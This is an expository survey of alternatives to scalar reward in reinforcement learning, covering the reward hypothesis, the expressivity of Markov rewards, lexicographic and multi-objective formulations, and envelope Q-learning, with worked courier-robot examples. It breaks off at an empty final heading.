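# Alternatives to scalar reward for representing the consequences of actions in learning agents

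## What a reward signal is and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Go, to control robots and, more recently, to improve language models.

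A scalar reward gives the agent one number per step, which leaves out much of what its action did. If a robot knocks over a vase while delivering a parcel, its reward combines both effects into a single number. Researchers have proposed many ways to keep more of this information, such as using several rewards, predictions of what will happen next, or written criticism instead of a score. Nearly all of these proposals borrow from the same standard formalism, even when they object to part of it.

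### The standard formalism

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, is the usual reference for the basic terms. At each time step, the agent observes the state, which is whatever information about its surroundings bears on what happens next, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent picks actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

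States and actions can be as elaborate as the designer likes, but the reward is a single number. For a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that produces a useful chemical, the state might be a list of sensor readings and ingredients, and each action a pair of targets for temperature and stirring rate. The reward is the rate at which the bioreactor produces the chemical. Whether a single number can represent every goal is a separate dispute. Sutton and Barto's answer, in their *Reinforcement Learning* lecture slides, is "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

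The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards that follow the present moment, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the discount two jobs. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it gives the agent a reason to hurry: with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. For a task that is certain to end, γ can be 1, and then nothing is discounted.

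Since the future is uncertain, the agent works with expected returns. The value function v(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and the action-value function q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a. A state's value therefore depends on later rewards as well as the immediate one. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an agent that moves at random on a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for bumping into the edge. One special square gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because it sends the agent to a spot where bumps are likely. Another gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3, because it sends the agent to a spot with a positive expected return.

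Values at neighbouring states have to agree with one another, and the Bellman equation states how:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γv(s′) ]

Here p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r, and the second sum runs over every pair of s′ and r. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy may choose and the outcomes that may follow. For example, the four neighbours of the grid's centre have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.75. Moving to any of them gives a reward of 0, so the centre's value should be 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.7, which matches the value in the grid.

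### Where the reward comes from

Sutton and Barto treat the reward as computed outside the agent, even when the computation physically happens inside a robot's body. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will, and somebody else has to write it.

In a game, the rules mostly determine the reward. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against also rewarding captured pieces, since the agent might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Leaving out such rewards makes rewards rare. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) tests its Dreamer agent on a Minecraft task in which a player has up to 36,000 steps to work through a sequence of 12 items, and most of those steps bring no reward.

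A robot's task has no built-in scoring rules, so the designer has to choose the rewards. An arm that moves objects might earn +1 for each object it places and a small penalty at every step for jerky motion. A robot that collects empty cans might earn +1 per can and −3 whenever its battery dies and it needs rescuing. The designer chose to make one rescue offset three cans; the task itself doesn't determine that ratio. Language models can now do some of this design work. Murphy describes Eureka, a system in which a language model proposes reward functions as Python code, reinforcement learning trains a simulated robot hand on each one, and the results go back to the language model for another round. The hand learned to spin a pen with its fingertips.

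For a language model in training, the reward often comes from an automatic test. AlphaProof, which builds on a language model to prove theorems, receives 1 if its formal proof is correct and 0 if it is not. A proof with one faulty line gets the same 0 as meaningless text. *STRIDE* (2026), a method that trains models on step-by-step written feedback, notes that a score maps many different errors onto one value, so it does not show where or why the reasoning failed. *SynAct* (2026) proves that when every attempt at a task fails, a measure of success cannot distinguish one decision from another, even though the attempts may have ended in quite different states.

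A common remedy is to add a second measurement to the reward. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for agents that search for documents before answering a question. The reward is the answer's score, between 0 and 1, plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right material, so a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one. The bonus helps distinguish between attempts whose answers all scored zero, and either of two versions of it did so in 35 of 183 such groups. But the reward is still a single number, so an agent that finds everything and answers wrongly gets 0.25, the same as one that finds nothing and gives an answer worth 0.25.

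### Two routes with the same value

For example, a courier robot can take one of two routes through a building. The designer sets a reward of +1 for each parcel delivered and −0.5 for each vase broken, and future rewards are not discounted.

| Route | Parcels delivered | Vases broken | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

Parcels and vases are features here, meaning measured aspects of what happened, and their rewards per unit form the weight vector w = (1, −0.5). Suppose the rewards on route A arrive in the order +1, −0.5, +1, −0.5, +1. Applied backwards from the end of the route, the Bellman equation gives a value of 1 just before the last delivery, 0.5 before the second vase, then 1.5, then 1, and finally 2 at the start. For route B, the same calculation gives 1 and then 2. At the fork where the robot has to choose, both routes therefore have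 a value of 2, and the robot can't tell from these values that the routes differ.

The example compresses information twice. The weights turn the features of each step into one reward, and the sum turns the whole sequence of rewards into one value. On route A, the sum hides the two rewards of −0.5. Someone who had kept a log of the rewards could still find those entries and guess what they were. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) notes that the value function replaces individual reward sequences with their discounted sums. If the designer had instead given a single reward of 2 at the end of either route, the log would not have helped either.

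The total is enough for the robot as specified. The designer declared two vases to be worth one parcel, so the routes are equal and the robot can choose either. But the counts can't be recovered from the total, which matters to anyone with a different question, such as the owner of the vases, and to the robot itself if the relative values of vases and parcels change.

### Signal, stored prediction and objective

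People who argue about scalar reward tend not to distinguish between the signal an agent receives, the predictions it stores and the objective it maximises, even though these can differ greatly within one agent.

In the usual setting, only the evaluation is scalar. The agent also observes states, and the courier robot's camera may well have a clear view of the broken china. *Reward as Observation* (2026) shows how removing these observations limits an agent. Its agents choose actions using only the history of their own actions and rewards. Standard algorithms can train them on tasks with up to six dimensions, but only if the reward varies informatively everywhere. From a single reward, such an agent can infer its distance from the goal but not the direction, so it needs at least two exploratory moves to work out where it is.

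*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) points out that a reward model that outputs one score gives the agent one dimension of feedback, however many parameters the model has. The paper's further conclusion, that the agent can improve along only one direction in the space of qualities and leaves all the others uncontrolled, holds for a small step from a given point but is too strong as a general claim. A score can depend on many qualities at once, and if it has a single peak, reaching that peak determines the values of all of them. However, the agent cannot tell from a single score which quality changed it.

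Dreamer is an agent that stores a lot of information. Its world model, a neural network that predicts the outcomes of possible actions, compresses camera images into an internal state. The model then predicts the next internal state, the reward and whether the episode will continue, and reconstructs the image. A second network, the critic, learns a distribution of possible returns. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on 14 tasks, stopping either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstruction from shaping the internal state. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction, which has nothing to do with reward. Reconstructing pixels may not be essential, though. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) announces Dreamer-CDP, a variant that closes the performance gap left by earlier attempts to do without reconstruction.

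Dreamer still has an ordinary scalar objective. Its third network, the actor, maximises the discounted return with γ at 0.997, a horizon of about 333 steps, and the algorithm averages the critic's distribution into one expected value before using it to train the actor. If Dreamer controlled the courier robot with the discount switched off, it could predict the shards on the floor of route A in some detail and still rank the two routes equal, because it compares them only by expected return.

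The reward that trains an agent can also be a prediction. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* presents Dreamer 4, an agent that practises inside its world model, where a learned reward model predicts whether an imagined attempt has succeeded. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) consider a related possibility, that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. They accept that this could happen in a machine, but would rather build the rewards in by hand than wait for an agent to develop them, which seems more practical where designers know what the rewards should be.

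### How to compare the alternatives

We can compare the alternatives by asking how an agent acquires the representation, whether it transfers to new tasks or other agents, and how anyone can check it. The plain value function gives a baseline for each question.

An agent can learn a value function by averaging the returns that followed each visit to a state. The average approaches the true value as the visits accumulate. The agent can also use the Bellman equation after every step, comparing the stored v(s) with r + γv(s′) and moving v(s) a fraction of the way toward it. Both methods need only the agent's own run of states, actions and rewards, which Carvalho and colleagues call a "trajectory of experience". Here, an agent has "experienced" a consequence if it learned about it from its own interaction with its surroundings, whether or not it is conscious. The courier robot's values are experienced,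 but the price of a vase is not, because the designer wrote it down. Dreamer's actor is a borderline case because it learns from imagined trajectories, generated by a model that learned from real ones.

Value functions transfer poorly. If a corridor closes or a price changes, a world model needs correcting only at that point, while stored values may be wrong at every state from which the agent could have reached it. Vamplew and colleagues make the stronger claim that an agent which has observed only its current reward "has no basis for adapting its behaviour" when the reward changes significantly. This is true of an agent that stores only values. An agent like Dreamer could keep its model of the building, learn the new rewards and use the model to practise again, so the problem is more with the stored values than with the scalar signal. Values are even harder to transfer to another agent,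 because a value is an expected return under one policy and is of little use to a robot that moves differently or can carry only one parcel.

An engineer can check a value function by sending the robot down route A many times and comparing the average return with the stored value of 2, or by testing whether neighbouring values satisfy the Bellman equation. The courier's values pass both tests, but the engineer still does not know that route A breaks vases. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single-objective system can explain its choice only by reporting the state it perceived and the fact that its action maximised reward. A forecast of "three parcels, two vases" can be tested better, because somebody can walk the route and count. Written criticism and patterns of activity inside a neural network also contain more information than a score, but they cannot be checked by counting in this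 way, and any check has to start by establishing what they refer to.

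## Which goals a single reward can express

Richard Sutton has also made a bolder claim than "surprisingly flexible". His reward hypothesis, which dates from 2004, holds that any goal or purpose can be adequately described as maximising the expected total of one numerical reward that the agent receives. If that is right, the courier robot's owner could write any goal as one number per step. The hypothesis is only about describing goals. Silver and colleagues make the further claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, which Vamplew and colleagues dispute.

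Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a single policy that picks one action in each state, the hypothesis is true and easy to prove. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a reward of +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other makes that policy optimal. But a designer who can write this reward already knows what the robot should do in every state, so has little need for reinforcement learning.

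### From preferences to rewards

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from preferences instead. They define a history as a finite record of what an agent observed and did. A goal is a ranking of histories and of gambles over histories, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the gamble it produces always ranks at least as high as the other's.

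Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of options, even if the verdict is that they are equally good. It forbids having no view, as an owner might who cannot compare prompt deliveries with the survival of an heirloom.
- Transitivity forbids cycles, such as preferring route A to route B, B to C, and C to A.
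- Independence requires that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a toss of the same coin between B and C. It forbids letting the comparison of A and B depend on what else might have happened.
- Continuity applies when A is better than B and B is better than C. Some gamble between A and C must then be exactly as good as B, which forbids treating C as so bad that no chance of it is small enough to accept.

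Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four exactly when it orders options by the expected value of some utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome. The designer can turn this utility into a reward by giving the robot, after each step t, the increase in utility u(h·t) − u(h), where h is the history before t and h·t is the history including t. These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history. However, each reward may depend on everything that has happened, and a robot with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

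To derive a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about time called temporal γ-indifference. Suppose a step t can come before either of two histories, A and B. The preference for t-then-A over t-then-B must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. If γ(t) is 1 and the two histories are equally likely, the agent must not care which one t delays. An earlier step can therefore weaken or erase a preference about what follows, but cannot reverse it.

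A ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r and a discount γ with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which has the same form as the Bellman equation: the next reward plus the discounted value of the rest. Bowling and colleagues also provide a computer-checked version of the theorem and an efficient algorithm for building r and γ from the preferences. One difference from the standard formalism is that γ can change from step to step. Strictly, then, a well-behaved goal may need two numbers per step. The designer can multiply them together and send a single number, but only by keeping track of all the earlier discounts.

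### Two corridors

Goals that no Markov reward can express are easy to find. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks in which the designer names a set of acceptable policies, and ask whether a reward can make exactly those policies optimal. In their simplest interesting example where no reward can, the agent must act differently in two states. Requiring the agent to act the same way in both states fails for the same reason.

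Suppose the courier shuttles forever between an east and a west corridor, keeping left or right in each. The side it chooses doesn't affect where it goes next. To avoid confusing people, the owner wants it to keep to the same side in both corridors, but doesn't mind which. If the state is just the current corridor, the courier has four deterministic policies, LL, RR, LR and RL, where the first letter is its side in the east corridor and the second its side in the west.

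Since the choices do not affect the visits, the value of each policy is an east part plus a west part. LL and RR together use each of the four parts once, and so do LR and RL. Therefore

v(LL) + v(RR) = v(LR) + v(RL)

If LL and RR both have the highest possible value, M, the right-hand side is 2M. Neither mixed policy can exceed M, so both must equal it. Any reward that makes both uniform policies optimal therefore makes the mixed ones optimal too. Even the weaker requirement that both uniform policies beat the mixed ones is impossible to meet, because the two sides would then be unequal. To keep LL and RR equal, a bonus for keeping left in the east has to be offset by a bonus for keeping right in the west, and LR receives both.

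A single reward can express the goal of keeping to one side if the state includes the side the robot took in the previous corridor. The reward is 1 whenever the robot repeats that side and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, always keeping left earns 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Always keeping right earns the same return, while the two mixed policies never repeat a side and earn 0.

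The axioms explain the difference. The owner wants left in the west after left in the east, but right after right. Without memory in the state, an earlier step therefore reverses a later preference, which temporal indifference forbids. With memory, "left after left" and "left after right" are different steps and can have different rewards. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives a general construction of this kind. An earlier paper, *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove), gives an algorithm that works out what to add to the state when a designer writes rewards as formulas about the past.

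Abel and colleagues also found failures like this in cases that were not contrived. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in almost every setting they tried, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the policies in a set became less alike. But random sets are a poor guide to what people want, so these shares do not measure how often real goals are inexpressible.

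Abel and colleagues give algorithms that determine whether a reward can express a particular goal and, if so, return one, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests treating a negative answer as a sign that the state leaves out something the task needs. The algorithms require a complete model of the environment, however, which the designer of a learning agent often lacks. A reward found for one environment may also fail in another, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

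### Trade-offs, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a higher standard by requiring a reward to rank every policy correctly, including mediocre ones, because training rarely finds the best policy. They work out which tasks in three areas meet this standard.

A single reward can express a goal with several objectives only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. The courier's original goal is such a sum, with weights of 1 for a parcel and −0.5 for a vase. A single reward cannot express a goal that puts one objective strictly before another, maximises whichever objective is doing worst, or maximises one while keeping another above a threshold, except in special cases where the extra rule makes no difference.

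For example, suppose the owner wants as many parcels as possible but will tolerate at most one broken vase per trip on average. Route A delivers three parcels and breaks two vases, and route B delivers two and breaks none. The best permitted policy is to toss a fair coin at the fork, which gives averages of 2.5 parcels and one broken vase. No scalar reward can make the coin toss the only optimal policy, because the toss's value is the average of the two routes' values. With the original penalty of half a parcel per vase, the routes tie and the toss is optimal, but so is always taking route A, which exceeds the vase limit.

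Bowling and colleagues show that constraints like this can violate independence. The owner prefers B to A because A exceeds the budget. But when each is mixed half and half with B, the owner prefers the mixture of A and B to B alone.

Risk aversion is harder to express with a single reward. An ordinary agent prefers a 50% chance of a reward of 11 to a certain reward of 5, because the gamble's expected reward is 5.5. A cautious owner might value a total reward of x at √x, which makes the certain 5 worth 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66. But a second 5 would then add only √10 − √5, or 0.93, so the right reward depends on how much the agent has already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, the returns of two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories the same way can differ only by a change of scale and a constant. This rules out the square root and the other standard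 formulas for risk aversion.

Memory can help here too. The owner with the square root satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so a robot that records its earnings can have a suitable reward. Memory only sometimes helps with a penalty on variance. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem in one example to a violation of temporal indifference, and they recover the best policy there by enlarging the state. But a variance penalty can also violate independence, which memory cannot fix. If the score is the mean minus three times the variance, a certain 1 beats a certain 0. If each is then mixed half and half with a certain 0, the first becomes a gamble that scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, while the second still scores 0, so the ranking reverses.

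Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The courier doesn't have to go back, but it must stay out of any room whose door locks behind it. If the designer has mapped the building, an ordinary reward can penalise entering those rooms. But the rooms to avoid differ between buildings, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward captures a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment's dynamics. They conclude that rewards largely fail to capture modal tasks. That seems right for a robot sent into unfamiliar buildings and less so for one that works in a single building.

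One might hope that some richer way of specifying goals would settle the matter. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 of them, asking for all 289 ordered pairs whether one formalism can express every policy ranking that the other can. Several practical formalisms turn out to have different blind spots:

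| Formalism | How it specifies a goal | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | A Markov reward plus a finite memory | Cannot express some rankings that jump when a policy changes slightly |
| Linear temporal logic | A formula that is true or false of each trajectory | Cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
| Limit-average reward | The average reward over an endless run | Ignores differences that occur only early on |

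The most expressive formalisms can rank policies in almost any way, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. For instance, a formalism that combines several expected returns by an arbitrary formula is very expressive, but the proof uses a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. A small problem with 100 states and four actions would need 40,000 rewards. Their comparison of formalisms covers only a constant discount and policies without memory, so a designer who can enlarge the state has more options than it suggests.

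### Goals that allow no exchange

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom but keeps completeness, transitivity and independence. It builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem, which shows that preferences satisfying these three axioms correspond to a list of utilities compared lexicographically. The first utility decides, and later ones matter only to break ties.

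A further axiom, memorylessness, extends this to sequences of events. It requires each event either to leave preferences about the future unchanged or to make everything after it irrelevant. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ). This is the earlier equation, except that r(e) is now a list of rewards and the matrix Γ(e) replaces the discount. The form of Γ ensures that a lower priority can never override a higher one.

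Their main example contains one critically unsafe outcome. A "Safety First" axiom ranks every gamble with any chance of that outcome below every gamble with none. Two numbers are then enough to represent the preferences: the probability of staying safe, and an ordinary utility for comparing equally safe options. If route A carried a one-in-a-billion chance of knocking someone down the stairs and route B carried none, the courier would take B even if it could deliver a million more parcels by taking A.

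Lexicographic goals are easier to handle than constraints. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, if the discounts are below 1, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. A constrained goal may require choosing actions at random, as with the vase budget, and its best policy may depend on where the robot starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic goals satisfy and constraints can violate. But strictly lexicographic goals rarely fit real problems. Estimates of risk for two real routes will almost never be exactly equal, so the number of parcels would hardly ever affect which route a strictly lexicographic courier chose. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon, and that a simpler scalar reward may do when the environment is known and fixed.

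### Whether the axioms are reasonable

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a goal which violates the axioms is a bad goal. The vase budget example supports this reply. Suppose the coin at the fork comes up for route A. The robot will now break two vases, and the owner's own ranking favors B. If the robot stays on A, it acts against that ranking, but if it switches, it can never carry out the plan the owner ranked first. An owner with an annual budget for vases has good reason to care about averages, but the outcome to rank is then the whole year, and a robot that keeps a running count of breakages can have a reward that penalizes each one more heavily as the budget runs out.

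Psychologists have shown that human choices often depart from the axioms, but Bowling and colleagues point out that behaving irrationally in pursuit of a goal doesn't make the goal itself irrational.

Completeness is harder to defend. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) treat the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that shape the field too strongly. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they argue that some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure. Writing a single reward forces the designer to invent one. The courier at the fork still has to pick a route, but picking one doesn't show that it was better than the other, or even equally good.

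Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan object to independence because of the Allais paradox. In one version, many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a three-in-four chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both. The three authors conclude that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. That is too broad, since the owner with the square root is risk-averse and satisfies independence. They want designers to know what a reward commits them to and to be open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't reject the hypothesis.

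Hamidi and Deacon (2025) approach the argument from biology in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. In their account, an organism's ultimate goal is to persist and replicate, but evolution has no fixed objective and fills different niches with organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank on one scale. They see this as a failure of the completeness axiom. But that axiom concerns one agent's ranking of its own outcomes, so each organism could have a complete ranking even if the organisms can't be ranked against each other.

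Their argument about an organism's everyday goals is stronger. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget has the same kind of goal as the owner of the vases, and can violate independence in the same way. Hamidi and Deacon concede that having many drives is not a problem in itself. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and if their weights vary with context, the state can include that context. Much therefore depends on whether the budget limits an average. An animal that dies when its blood sugar leaves the survivable range, and collects no reward afterwards, has an ordinary scalar objective.

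Defenders of the hypothesis can also enlarge the state, as in the corridors. If the state can include unlimited memory, a reward exists for every goal that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, which makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. But more memory can make learning harder. Remembering one previous side only doubles the number of states, whereas 30 choices between left and right can produce over a billion different logs. The robot would almost never see the same log twice, so it could not learn values by averaging over repeated visits.

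### Expressing a goal and learning it

A reward can express a goal perfectly without helping an agent learn to achieve it. Abel and colleagues distinguish between a reward that defines a task and one that leaves "bread crumbs" to help the agent find a solution. AlphaProof's all-or-nothing reward defines its task exactly but provides no bread crumbs. Abel and colleagues' theorems concern only whether a reward can define a task.

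Abel and colleagues also compared two rewards on a small grid containing a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The designer accepts only two very cautious policies, which never step towards the fire from a square beside it and rely on slips to make progress. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, a standard learning algorithm learned a policy close to these but not quite the same. With a reward that their method had built from the two acceptable policies, the algorithm quickly learned one of them. This is more a check on the method than a fair comparison of the rewards, because the designer had to know the acceptable policies before building the reward.

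An agent can also learn goals that no scalar reward expresses. Skalse and Abate suggest that if a goal is a smooth function of several expected returns, an algorithm could estimate each return separately and adjust the policy to increase the function's value.

Even where a suitable reward exists, the designer may not manage to convey it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that a person's goal has a reward and ask how an agent could recover it from the person's choices between short stretches of behaviour. In their example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and prefers to see it move left, wrongly believing that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. An agent that knows the true layout, and assumes that the person does too, concludes that the left edge is valuable in itself. Marklund and Van Roy instead model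 each choice as based on the reward so far plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. Because that estimate accounts for the mistaken belief, the agent can recover the reward for reaching the treasure.

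## Vector rewards and distributions over returns

Designers often can't say in advance how heavily to penalize an agent for breaking a vase. Multi-objective reinforcement learning lets them postpone the decision by giving the agent a separate reward for each objective. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps a single reward, but the agent predicts all the returns that might follow an action and how likely each one is, whereas an ordinary agent predicts only their average.

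### One reward per objective

Suppose the courier robot receives +1 for each parcel and −1 for each broken vase, and keeps the two totals separate. The return of route A is the list (3, −2), and the return of route B is (2, 0). The robot can learn such lists from experience because each entry satisfies its own Bellman equation.

Lists of values are harder to rank than single numbers. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Route B dominates a route that delivers two parcels and breaks one vase, but neither A nor B dominates the other. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the values of all such policies make up the Pareto front.

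Someone still has to pick a point on the front. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) notes that this requires a utility function, which turns a list into one number, and a rule about when to apply it. Turning the list into a number is called scalarisation, and the simplest method is a weighted sum. With a penalty of half a parcel per vase, routes A and B both score 2, and B scores higher if the penalty is any larger.

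Weighted sums can't pick out every point on the front. Suppose the courier serves a north and a south office and has three possible routes, which deliver (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 2) parcels. No route dominates another. If the two weights add to 1, the shared route always scores 2, while the better of the other two scores at least 2.5. An owner who wants to treat the offices equally might use the utility min(x, y), which scores each route by its worse-served office. The shared route then scores 2 and the other two score 0.

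### When to average and when to score

When outcomes are uncertain, it also matters whether the utility function is applied before or after averaging. Suppose a policy has an even chance of producing a return of (2, 0) or (0, 2), and the utility is min(x, y). The average return is (1, 1), which has a utility of 1. But each possible return has a utility of 0, so the average utility is 0.

An agent can average its vector returns and then score the average, which researchers call "scalarised expected returns", or score each possible return and then average the scores, which they call "expected scalarised returns". Mertens and colleagues give an example of each. A company that edits thousands of videos a day cares about its average power use and delay, so it should average first. A patient who will undergo a treatment only once should score each possible outcome first. If the score is a weighted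 sum of the objectives, both methods give the same result.

Scalarising returns before averaging them, rather than after, can reverse the ranking of two policies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) compares a policy that earns 1.5 per step on average in each of two objectives with one that earns 1 in each. The first is better on average, but its scalarised return is zero in every run, so anyone who cares about individual runs should prefer the second.

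The order also determines how much the gap in weighted sums matters. If the offices care only about long-run averages, the courier can choose between the north-only and south-only routes by coin toss, which averages (2.5, 2.5) and beats the shared route. If every day has to be fair, the coin toss scores 0 and the shared route scores 2, but maximizing a weighted sum will never select the shared route.

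*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that the Bellman equation fails when individual runs are scored with a non-linear utility, because the utility does not distribute over the sum of present and future rewards. For example, a morning delivery of (2, 0) and an afternoon delivery of (0, 2) each score 0 but together score 2, so the robot has to remember the morning's deliveries to know what to do in the afternoon.

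Some problems require applying the utility in more than one order at once. Mertens and colleagues simulate a company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances every day for 30 days. A worker's dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random variation. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. They train one agent for each way of applying the utility, and a fourth on the product of all three.

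| What the utility scores | Schedule the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Each day's doses | Workers mostly stay on the tasks that suit their skill |
| Each month's total doses | Workers rotate and end near 400, with some days over the daily limit |
| The average of the monthly totals | The two most skilled rotate, at the expense of the least skilled |
| All three | The least skilled worker mostly gets the most toxic task |

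The first schedule shows how a daily score can miss a monthly harm. The most skilled worker gets 17.5 a day on the worst task, which is under the daily limit but adds up to 525 over the month. The last schedule is alarming because the least skilled worker gets about 56 a day on that task. Mertens and colleagues take this to mean that the company needs more staff or better protection. But the utility function is also a cause, because it adds up the three workers' scores, so keeping two workers safe can make up for harming the third. The experiment is a small proof of concept, with three random seeds per method.

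### Envelope Q-learning

If the owner's weights are unknown or likely to change, an agent can learn good policies for all possible weights in advance. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced a way to do this with a single neural network that takes a state s and a weight vector w as inputs. For each action a, the network outputs a list Q(s, a, w) of the expected total of each objective if the agent takes a and then acts as well as possible for an owner with weights w.

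Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent draws random weights w for an episode. It usually takes the action with the highest score w·Q(s, a, w), and sometimes a random one.
2. It stores each step with the full list of rewards r, so that it can reuse the step under any weights.
3. It draws a batch of stored steps and a batch of weights. For each pair, it computes a target y = r + γQ(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* are the action a and the weights w′ from the batch that maximise w·Q(s′, a, w′).
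4. It adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a, w) closer to y. At first it compares the two lists entry by entry, and later it increasingly compares only their scores under w.

The third step is new. Earlier methods searched over actions but used only the predictions stored for the current weights. Suppose the network has so far found one route for a careful owner, with value (1, 0), and route B for a less careful owner, with value (2, 0). An earlier method would keep 1 as the careful owner's best score until it found a better route using the careful owner's weights. Envelope Q-learning also scores route B with those weights, gets 2, and uses the prediction for route B as the target.

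Yang and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind converge to the best achievable score for every weight vector. Their neural network only approximates these updates, so they also tested it on four tasks, against an earlier method that updates one set of weights at a time:

| Task | Measure | Earlier method | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine looking for treasure | Coverage of the best policies | 0.989 | 0.994 |
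| Tree with 64 fruits, six nutrients | Coverage of the best policies | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Restaurant booking by dialogue | Average utility | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| *Super Mario Bros.*, five objectives | Average utility | 163 | 321 |

Coverage runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the best policies that the agent found with the share of its policies that were among the best. The difference is tiny on the simple submarine task and larger on the others. Results on *Super Mario Bros.* vary widely, with a standard deviation of 147 across five runs for the envelope method.

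A new owner can give the trained agent different weights, and it will change its behaviour without further training. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the agent could infer the weights from scalar rewards alone. After 15 episodes of a fruit tree task that rewarded only protein, it put a weight of 0.96 on protein. After 100 episodes of *Super Mario Bros.*, it gave the largest weight to the rewarded objective in only three of five versions of the game. In one of the other two, which rewarded only eliminating enemies, the agent put 0.39 on coins and 0.23 on enemies.

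The method handles only weighted sums, so it would never choose the shared route between the two offices. It also can't account for anything the owner cares about that isn't on the list of objectives.

### Newer methods

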